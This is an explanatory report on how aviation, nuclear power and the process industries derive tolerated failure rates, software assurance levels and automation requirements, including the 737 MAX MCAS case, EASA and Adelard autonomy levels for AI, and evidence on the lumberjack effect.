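The tolerated failure rates in the robot's table of requirements were illustrative, but an aircraft manufacturer has to derive each rate from what would happen if the function failed. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules requires this for large aeroplanes, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. The FAA updated the rule and the guidance together in August 2024, and the FAA's severity classes now match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

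### From a function to a tolerated rate

Engineers start by listing what the aircraft has to do, such as control its pitch, slow down on the runway and warn the pilots of a stall, without considering which computer or cable does the job. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, because the consequences can be very different. An autopilot that switches off in level flight with a clear warning gives the pilots a little more work, while one that suddenly pushes the nose down near the ground could kill everyone on board.

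Even complicated equipment can have a short list of failures. Some aircraft have a system that predicts windshear, an abrupt change in the wind that can force a landing aircraft down. Its software may be complex, but the FAA reduces its potential failures to three: false alerts, misleading information, and no prediction.

The engineers then classify each failure by its consequences, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and whatever else the crew would be dealing with. It makes no difference whether the rules require the equipment. A transponder, which identifies the aircraft to controllers, may be compulsory but capable only of minor failures, while an optional autopilot may be capable of a catastrophic one. The class determines how often the failure may occur:

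| Class | Typical consequences | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, much smaller safety margins, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
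| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These figures are orders of magnitude, because data on component failures is rarely precise. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the FAA may accept a calculated rate of up to three times the figure. It doesn't require a calculation for minor failures.

Classification is less objective than the table suggests. Engineers can measure how often a part fails, but someone has to judge how severe the result would be. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) points out that this leaves room to argue for a milder class. Moving a failure from catastrophic to hazardous, or from hazardous to major, raises the tolerated failure rate 100-fold.

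### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities assumed that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faulty systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. They wanted a new aircraft to do no worse, so they limited severe accidents caused by faulty systems to one in 10 million flight hours.

An older European text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, derives the same limit from accident history but notes that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets an overall limit until they have analysed all its systems. The British authorities avoided this problem by assuming that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and giving each an equal share of the limit. That share is one in a billion.

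The risks from separate failures add up. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. A possible catastrophic failure that only just meets the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening in that fleet. With 100 such possible failures, one would expect six accidents, and with 1,000, one would expect 60. A manufacturer that keeps adding critical functions can therefore make an aircraft more dangerous even though each function meets its limit.

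The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It stresses that the figure is an aid to judgement and not a target accident rate. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below that figure isn't enough.

### Splitting the figure among components

Suppose two computers control an aircraft's pitch, and either can do the job alone. Losing both would prevent a safe landing, so this failure is catastrophic. To find out how reliable each computer has to be, engineers draw a fault tree, with the catastrophic event at the top and everything that could cause it below. They add the probabilities of rare causes when any one of them is enough, and multiply the probabilities of independent causes that have to occur together.

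Assume that each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, that a flight lasts 2.5 hours, and that both computers work at the start. (The failure rate is illustrative.) Then:

- the probability that a given computer fails during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵
- the probability that both fail is (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰
- dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a quarter of the limit

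Two fairly ordinary computers therefore give a system that fails once in four billion hours, but only if their failures are independent. The multiplication for the robot and its monitor depended on the same condition.

Suppose that 1% of each computer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a leak above the shelf they sit on. The leak alone would then make the pair fail once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit and 400 times the rate from independent failures. Making the leak rarer wouldn't satisfy the FAA. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however low its calculated rate. It makes only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable person would rule it out. The manufacturer therefore has to move the computers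 apart or protect them.

To find such common causes, engineers check which equipment sits close together in each part of the aircraft. They consider outside events, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, that could damage several systems at once. They also look for shared mistakes in specification, design or maintenance.

An unnoticed failure causes a similar problem. If the second computer is a standby that mechanics test only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1 in 100 by the end of that period. Multiplying this by the first computer's failure rate gives one in 10 million per hour again. Mechanics or an automatic check would have to test the standby every 10 hours to bring the rate down to one in a billion per hour.

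The FAA also sets limits on the parts of such a pair, so that one very reliable component can't make up for a neglected one. When two failures together are catastrophic and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the hidden one must have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

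In the FAA's worked example, seven combinations of failures lead to the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the overall limit, but three combinations break one of the extra rules. In one of these three, the hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000 because the aircraft can fly for 1,000 hours before anyone checks for it.

### Why software gets a level

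The two pitch computers may also run the same program. An error in it could then stop both at once, and nobody has a good figure for the probability of that to put in the fault tree. Worn parts fail at a fairly steady rate across a fleet, but a programming error causes a failure every time its triggering conditions arise and never otherwise. The failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions occur, but engineers who knew the conditions would fix the error rather than estimate its rate. Fisher and colleagues note that such low probabilities are hard to quantify at all. A later section discusses how far testing can help.

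For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of failure, the higher the level of rigour this work requires. During a consultation on Europe's version of the guidance, Airbus objected that assigning such a level is not a safety objective. EASA partly accepted the comment, but replied that for development errors it translates "extremely improbable", the official term for the one-in-a-billion class, into a level of confidence in the development process.

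Both authorities recognise the software standard DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Its levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. The levels rank the consequences of a failure, not how much the machine does without a human, so a program that only displays the aircraft's attitude can need Level A.

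At Level A, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also trace in the other direction, because code without a requirement might do something nobody asked for. Someone other than its author must check much of the work. The developers then measure structural coverage, which is how thoroughly the requirements-based tests exercise the code.

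A simplified rule for spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing, shows how strict this is. They deploy if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough for Level A:

| Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
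| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show that this condition affects the result by itself. The first and third do the same for weight on the wheels, and the third and fourth for wheel spin. At Level B, the tests only have to produce both outcomes, so the first two would be enough, even though they would not show whether the wheel-spin signal has any effect.

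The evidence that DO-178C requires for Level A software gives reviewers good reason to think that the program matches its requirements, but it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. It also gives them much less reason to think that the requirements are right. DO-178C leaves most of the work of checking that to the engineers who analyse the whole aircraft.

### Landing in fog and following a path

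Aviation was already approving automated behaviour by its results long before the arguments about driverless cars. Automatic landing is the clearest example. The FAA's circular on landings in very low visibility, AC 120-28D, dates from 1999 and limits where the wheels may touch the runway:

- no earlier than 60 metres past the runway threshold
- no later than 823 metres past it
- with the outer landing gear no more than 21.3 metres from the centreline

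The probability of breaking each limit must be no higher than one in a million per landing. On a runway about 46 metres wide, the third limit leaves the outer wheels roughly 1.5 metres from the edge.

An engineer can use such a requirement to calculate how accurately the aircraft must steer. Suppose the outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, which leaves 16.3 metres for steering error. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the runway, a one-in-a-million limit lies about 4.9 standard deviations from the middle. The standard deviation can then be no more than 3.3 metres, so about two landings in three have to be within 3.3 metres of the centreline. Real errors may not follow a bell curve, especially in gusts, so manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings in varied conditions and check the simulation against real landings.

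The operating context is part of the requirement. The FAA accepts an estimate that one landing in 100 has a crosswind above 20 knots. But if a system is designed to land in fog, the manufacturer has to assume fog in the safety analysis and can't take credit for fog being rare. And if a failure is dangerous only during landing, the manufacturer has to meet the limit for the landing itself, without averaging the risk over a long cruise.

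An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so some systems for landing in the worst visibility have to be "fail-operational", meaning that below a set height they can finish the landing after any single failure.

The touchdown limits don't depend on whether a pilot or an automatic system is flying. The same circular covers pilots who steer by hand using guidance on a head-up display, and they have to land in the same area. An autonomy level would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't change the standard either has to meet.

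Required navigation performance (RNP) applies the same idea to the whole route. The number after the letters gives the permitted sideways error in nautical miles. An aircraft on an RNP 1 route must stay within 1 nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of the path for at least 95% of flying time. Over the ocean the figure may be 4, and some mountain approaches require 0.3 or 0.1 (185 metres).

The error includes both mistakes in the aircraft's estimate of its position and imprecise steering by the pilot or autopilot, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement by improving either the estimate or the steering. For a tight approach, the crew may need the autopilot because they can't hold the path accurately enough by hand.

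A 95% accuracy requirement would be a weak guarantee by itself, since an aircraft could be dangerously far off its path the other 5% of the time. RNP therefore also requires monitoring, because an aircraft that has lost its position is much less dangerous if the pilots know. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for RNP 1, the crew must get an alert if the accuracy requirement is not met, or if the probability of being more than 2 nautical miles off the path exceeds 1 in 100,000.

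### The pilots in the calculation

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, as Boeing had specified.

Boeing had followed the usual steps, asking what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't and classifying this as a major failure in normal flight. The classification assumed that the pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. In the accidents, the crews had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings as well as the movement of the nose.

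Boeing also had evidence that pilots could respond more slowly than assumed. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the assumed time of about four seconds. The pilot judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing classified the MCAS failure as major. The rules allow a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours and allow a single faulty part to cause it. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the allowed rate would have been 10,000 times lower, and the rule against single failures would have prohibited this design.

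The method itself, like Boeing's analysis, is weak in its treatment of pilots. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a number on crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, an analyst may assume that the pilots will do the right thing, even when surprised, though the engineers must account for a relay that fails once in a million hours. EASA acknowledges in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that judging whether a design suits human abilities and limitations often involves a great deal of interpretation.

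After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failures and how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should check that the crew will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on it in time, and should consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. This makes the assumption that pilots will respond in time much harder to overlook, although somebody still has to judge whether it is realistic.

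For MCAS, a behaviour requirement for the pilots would have been more useful than an autonomy level. The level would have helped little because "human can intervene" was true of MCAS. Boeing could, for example, have required crews to regain control within four seconds while all the alerts from a failed sensor were active. Simulator tests with ordinary airline pilots could have shown that this requirement was unrealistic.

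### Machine learning and EASA's own levels

Manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering handles badly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. The first steps of the method still work for a machine-learning component. Engineers can ask what happens if it fails to detect the runway or reports one that isn't there, and classify the result.

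Development assurance is difficult for trained models. Adelard explains that reviewers can trace a model's behaviour back only as far as its data. Structural coverage is also almost meaningless. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph may exercise nearly all of the code.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) proposes "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Developers have to justify that the data covers the operating context, control how they train the model, and test it on data they kept separate. The paper also sorts AI applications into three levels:

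- Level 1 assists a human, perhaps by highlighting a runway in a camera image.
- Level 2 works in a team with a human, and may make some decisions and carry them out under the human's oversight.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the human steps in only when needed, or has no part in the operation at all.

This is an autonomy scale, introduced in an industry where several airlines had given up rigid levels. Under EASA's approach, the requirements for an application depend on both its AI level and how serious a failure would be. Even a Level 1 assistant could cause a catastrophe if it showed the pilots the wrong runway without indicating any uncertainty. The AI level mainly helps decide what the design has to do for the human, such as explaining its advice or making clear who is in charge.

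In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed technical specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3.

The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. By then the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing for an FAA meeting. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for two companion reports, one with supporting information and one on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

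Even after the standard is published, manufacturers can rely on it only once the FAA and EASA recognise it as a way to comply with their rules, as they did with DO-178C. If they do, a trained model might one day find the runway for an automatic landing, but the aircraft would still have to touch down within the same limits.

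## How nuclear power and the process industries specify safety functions

An aircraft's pitch control has to work for the whole flight, so aviation engineers measure its failures per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may go years without having to act, so its most important measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed.

### Shut down, cool and contain

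A safety function is meant to prevent or limit a hazard. Power reactors have three fundamental safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. Heat removal must continue after shutdown because the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6% of full power. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, three cores melted, and radioactive material escaped.

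The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is revising the principles that guide its inspectors. Under the draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), designers categorise each safety function by the consequence of failing to deliver it and the likelihood that the plant will need it. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. The final version is due in December, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026).

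Equipment is ranked separately, in three classes. Class 1 equipment is a principal means of performing a Category A function, while Classes 2 and 3 cover equipment that is less important to safety. The higher the class, the stricter the standards and the stronger the evidence an inspector expects. ONR (2024) describes the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset, as a large, complex software-based system in Class 1. It monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and EDF Energy says it also starts the systems that cool the reactor and seal the containment building.

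Human actions are classified too, so a pump, a program and an operator action such as opening a valve by hand can all appear on the same list, ranked by how much safety depends on them.

Engineers use layers of protection, called defence in depth, so that no item on the list should have to prevent an accident alone. Ordinary controls keep the reactor within its normal range, and the protection system shuts it down if they fail. If fuel is damaged anyway, the containment building should hold the radioactive material, and emergency plans protect people nearby if any escapes.

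### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, a reactor that began generating electricity in 1995, is a good British example of how a reliability figure shapes a design. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes the reactor's two protection systems. Each system has four channels that check the plant's measurements against fixed limits, and it acts when any two channels signal that it should.

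Voting stops one faulty channel from shutting down the reactor needlessly. It also helps to meet the single-failure criterion, under which no single random failure may stop the most important systems from working in any configuration in which the plant is allowed to run. If one of four channels is out for maintenance and another fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. A system with only three channels would have one left, which could not trigger a shutdown alone.

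At least three of the four channels have to fail together to block a shutdown. If each channel misses one demand in 100 and the channels fail independently, the probability of this is about 4 × (1/100)³, or 4 in a million.

But the four channels of the primary system run the same software, so one error could disable them all, as with the aircraft's two pitch computers. The designers claimed only that this system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is 25 times the figure for independent channels. British regulatory guidance has treated 1 in 10,000 as the best figure that current techniques can justify for a computer-based safety system. Without a special justification, designers can claim only about 1 failure in 10 demands for a safety system that uses complex technology.

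The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) explains this caution. Even fairly small programs almost always contain design faults, and tests reveal less about software than about most physical equipment. A beam that holds 10 tonnes will also hold 9, but a program that handles one pressure reading correctly may fail on the next. The committee concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases shouldn't depend on more. More recent research for ONR found that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately. The cap therefore reflects what people can demonstrate, and the software at Sizewell may have a failure probability well below 1 in 10,000.

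To justify even that figure, British practice requires evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and separate checks of the finished product. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one such check, which analysed the program's text without running it. Engineers also compared the program they had written with the contents of the memory chips, in case an error had been introduced between the two.

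The second protection system doesn't use a computer. A minister told Parliament, as Hansard (1989) records, that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against the "less unlikely faults". A simple calculation explains this division. The frequency of an accident, *f*, is

*f* = *d* × *p*

where *d* is how often a fault demands protection and *p* is the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the site will tolerate each kind of fault going unprotected once in 10 million years (an illustrative figure):

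| How often the fault occurs | How often the primary system would fail to stop it | Failures allowed in the secondary system |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Once in 100 years | Once in a million years | 1 in 10 demands |
| Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10 million years | No secondary system needed |

The secondary system is therefore most useful where faults are common, and it doesn't have to be especially reliable. But the calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. The Advisory Committee did not believe claims that two software systems were completely independent, even if different teams wrote the software. A system without software can't share a programming error with the primary one, but both could still act on the same wrong pressure limit. So ONR also wants the most important protection systems to detect a fault in more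 than one way, preferably by measuring different quantities.

Designers still pair different technologies. In the small reactor that Rolls-Royce is developing, a hardwired protection system is in Class 1 and the main reactor protection system, which is more complex, is in Class 2. The hardwired system has the higher class because more depends on it. ONR considers this arrangement good practice.

### What has to be automatic

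Sizewell's protection systems act without human approval, which would put them near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Their designers automated them because some faults develop too quickly for people to deal with, not because they had chosen a level on the scale.

In an ONR example with two alarms, an operator has time to respond when a measurement reaches "High". At "High High", the plant needs prompt action, so an automatic system takes over. Whether a person or an automatic system responds can therefore depend on the value of a single measurement.

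In the UK, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that a new reactor's safety case shouldn't depend on operators to start, adjust or stop a safety system within about 30 minutes of an alarm. Suppose that an alarm sounds one minute after a fault, and that cooling has to start by minute 50. Analysis suggests that the operators will understand the problem by minute 15 and need eight minutes to start the pumps. The safety case can't count on them to begin before minute 31, so it assumes that they finish at minute 39, which leaves 11 minutes to spare. If cooling had to start by minute 25, the pumps would have to start automatically, even though the operators would probably finish by minute 23.

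If the operators needed 45 minutes to understand the fault, the safety case would have to use that longer time. They wouldn't finish until minute 54, so the design would have to change.

The 30-minute rule is a convention, not a measurement of how long operators take. It is based on the view that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and many alarms are sounding. Designers must therefore provide equipment that can cope without operator action during that time. International guidance gives the same figure for control rooms and suggests 60 minutes for work elsewhere on the plant.

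ONR accepts exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver can be expected to react to an alarm much sooner, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop.

During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed, but they must not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow within about five minutes, and roughly half the core melted.

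The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review how designers divide work between people and machines. Designers first work out which functions the plant needs, then allocate each one to people, automation or both, and give their reasons. One plant can have an automatic shutdown, pumps that an operator starts an hour later and valves that someone turns by hand. The Defense Science Board wanted functions to be allocated in much the same way for drones.

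### Safety integrity levels

Refineries and chemical plants do have levels, but of a different kind. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, and the process industries have their own version, IEC 61511. Each level is an integrity requirement, which sets how rarely a function may fail and how rigorous its development must be:

| Safety integrity level | Failures allowed if the plant needs the function no more than once a year | Dangerous failures allowed per hour if it needs the function more often or all the time |
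|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The British cap for computer-based systems falls on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

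The filling control on a hypothetical petrol tank fails once in 10 years. If operators miss the "High" alarm one time in 10, the petrol reaches "High High" once in 100 years. A site that tolerates one overflow in 50,000 years therefore needs an automatic cut-off that fails no more than once in 500 demands, which is safety integrity level 2.

As with an aircraft's standby computer, the cut-off's reliability depends on how often someone tests it. If it develops hidden faults at a rate *λ* and mechanics test it at intervals of *T*, the average chance that it is broken when the petrol rises is about *λT*/2. With one hidden fault per 100 years and a test every year, that is 1 in 200. This is also within level 2 but isn't good enough for the tank, so a site needs the actual figure as well as the level. To make the cut-off reliable enough for the tank, the mechanics would have to test it about every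 five months.

A more serious weakness in the calculation for the tank is that it assumes the alarm will work when the gauge fails. In 2005 a tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed and the vapour exploded. Its gauge had stuck, so the staff didn't see the level rising, and the alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work either. If one gauge can cause the overfilling and silence the alarm, the operators can't be relied on to catch nine cases in 10. The example tank would then reach "High High" once in 10 years, and its cut-off could be allowed to fail only once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3.

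Like aviation's software levels, these levels don't measure independence from people. The cut-off closes a valve without human approval whether it is rated level 1 or level 4. ONR's definition of a safety system also separates function from reliability. It covers everything needed to detect a fault, decide what to do and act, but implies no particular reliability. Someone has to specify the required reliability after working out the consequences of failure.

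### Autonomy levels for AI in nuclear plants

Adelard's two reports of March 2026 for ONR bring autonomy levels into this industry. The first, on the characteristics of AI, proposes four:

- **Information:** the AI provides information, such as a summary of plant data, without suggesting what to do.
- **Advice:** it suggests an action, which an operator has to accept before anything happens.
- **Limited control:** it takes simple actions within a fixed range, such as moving one actuator, and an operator can veto them.
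- **Full autonomy:** it plans and carries out sequences of actions that affect several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

Adelard identifies a different assurance problem at each level. Operators can check information against other instruments, but only if they have time. Advice is harder to check because the reasons behind it are often obscure, and operators may trust it too much. With limited control, an analyst can list the ways the output could be wrong, such as a flow rate that is too high. With full autonomy, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions, so Adelard would tackle that level last.

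One table in the route map rates information and advice as low risk, limited control as medium and full autonomy as high. A second table rates the consequences of failure:

| Are the AI's failures easy to detect? | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Low | Medium |
| No | Low | Medium | High |

The two tables can rank the same components in opposite orders. The corrosion detector in the waste store only gives advice, so its autonomy rating is low, while a learned component that sets the robot's speed below a fixed cap has limited control and is rated medium. But when the detector misses corrosion, the container looks sound. If the site relies on these inspections to prevent leaks, the detector could be rated high in the second table. The speed controller would be rated low there, because a monitor can easily detect excessive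 speed and the cap keeps its effect minor. Adelard recognises the problem, warning that an advisory system can be high-risk if it could mislead operators about critical decisions.

The autonomy rating also partly repeats the other rating, because Adelard already considers human oversight when judging whether failures are easy to detect. The difference between limited control and full autonomy is mostly in how many things the AI can do, which a developer can describe better with a behaviour requirement, such as "change the flow through this valve by no more than 5%".

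The autonomy level is most useful early on. Adelard notes that it may be impossible to place an AI component in the second table before a full hazard analysis, but the component's designers should already know whether it will advise or act. A regulator can then use the level to help decide which proposals to examine first. Adelard bases its four stages of deployment on the possible consequences and on how well the rest of the system can contain a failure, not on the autonomy level, so a fully autonomous component with a safe state could come before a less autonomous one that is critical to safety. It also rejects discrete levels for ranking how hard a system is to assure.

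The US regulator, the NRC, classifies AI by level of autonomy, but its NUREG-0711 starts from the plant's functions. Adelard describes its own levels as similar to those in the NRC's strategic plan for AI, and a 2024 paper by the NRC, ONR and their Canadian counterpart sorts AI by both autonomy and the significance of its failures.

Neither of Adelard's tables includes how often the AI fails, because this may be very hard to estimate. Without that figure, an engineer can't calculate a probability of failure on demand or show that the component meets a safety integrity level.

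### Known demands and one safe action

Calculating failure frequency from demand rate does work for autonomous systems. The waste-store robot may fail to stop for a person once in 10,000 entries. If people walk in during patrols five times a year, that means one failure in 2,000 years. If staff start using the room as a short cut and walk in 500 times a year, it means one in 20 years, even though the robot is unchanged. The safety case therefore has to specify how often people may enter, and someone has to count the entries.

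Demands are harder to count when the system itself creates them. ONR expects a plant's ordinary controls not to call on its safety systems too often. A learned component that steers the robot is one of these controls, and the monitor has to intervene every time it steers the robot towards a container. If retraining makes this happen ten times as often, the robot will hit containers ten times as often with the monitor unchanged. Since nobody can reliably predict the effect of retraining, the site should measure the rate of interventions after every update and restrict the robot if the rate rises.

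How much time people have to respond matters well beyond reactors. The robot's operator has a tenth of a second, so stopping has to be automatic. A person in a level 3 car may get only several seconds' warning, compared with 30 minutes in a reactor's control room. Driving is much simpler than diagnosing a reactor fault, but the person in the car lacks the crane driver's main advantage of already being in control when the alarm sounds.

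A reactor's protection system has an important advantage over most autonomous systems, because it can shut the reactor down when there is doubt about its safety. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive but seldom dangerous as long as cooling continues, so designers can set the limits cautiously. They can also rely on a few physical measurements. A driverless car has to recognise a child from camera images, and braking hard for a shadow on a motorway may itself cause a crash.

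The rule that operators can't cancel a correct safety action depends on the same advantage, that shutting down a reactor is almost always right. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the pilots' only protection against MCAS was being able to switch it off.

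## Do autonomy levels predict how people and automation perform?

Designers would like to predict from a machine's autonomy level how well people will work with it, especially when it fails. The best-known prediction is that with more automation, people do routine work better and more easily but cope less well when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

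Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that guides surgeons during operations. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) The more the software does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be while it works, and the more their performance should suffer if it fails. The suggested reason for the drop in performance is that surgeons lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next.

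If this prediction is reliable, an approver could learn something important from a level alone, namely how far to trust the human fallback.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of these researchers and a colleague published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Of the four stages from acquiring information to acting, a system had a higher degree if it did more of the work at one stage, automated a later stage, or automated more stages. This definition can't rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage, which is the problem the airlines had with the autopilot and autothrottle. None of the experiments made such a comparison.

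The original papers rarely reported how large the effects were, so the team worked with rankings. Suppose an experiment tests three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. The performance ranks are then 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Comparing these ranks with the automation ranks of 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.82. The team calculated this figure for each experiment and averaged the results:

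| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Effect of more automation in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better in 12, worse in 1, no clear difference in 3 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, better in 1, no clear difference in 3 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, higher in 2, no difference in 4 |
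| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, higher in 2, no difference in 4 |

The averages all point in the predicted direction, but the evidence is much stronger for routine work than for failures. The team used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.03 for performance after failures. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold for significance. Rankings also discard the size of each effect, and a small experiment that detects nothing counts as a zero, as does a large one that finds no difference.

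The most striking result came from six experiments comparing automation that only helps people analyse a situation with automation that also helps them choose an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but apparently only two of the six experiments measured this, and the team made the comparison after seeing the data. If the figure is right, a designer mainly needs to know whether the machine helps choose actions, and the finer distinctions between levels matter less.

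Another weakness is who took part. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose conceptual objections to levels came up earlier, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students:

- Military personnel planned routes for simulated drones, a task outside their expertise. More automation made their routine performance worse.
- Active-duty military personnel did a futuristic task in a laboratory simulator. Automation made no difference to their routine performance or awareness.
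- Air traffic controllers worked in a medium-fidelity simulator. Automation made no difference on any measure.
- Airline pilots flew a full simulator, and more automation improved their routine performance.

For routine performance, these four experiments have an average correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.66 for the other 12. The gap is large, but some of the four were very small. One had six participants, and another had three in each condition. The four provide even less evidence about performance after a failure, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured it. So the lumberjack effect remains almost untested on professionals, and these experiments don't refute it.

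### Licensed operators in a simulated control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tried to fill this gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* by studying licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Eight crews carried out computerised procedures (step-by-step instructions for running the plant) at four degrees of automation. At the lowest degree, they did everything by hand.

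Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew was supposed to isolate by shutting a separate block valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown required the relief system to operate again, so a crew that hadn't isolated the valve risked losing coolant. The faulty valve and the disturbance varied between scenarios.

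The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews handled the fault, or their workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

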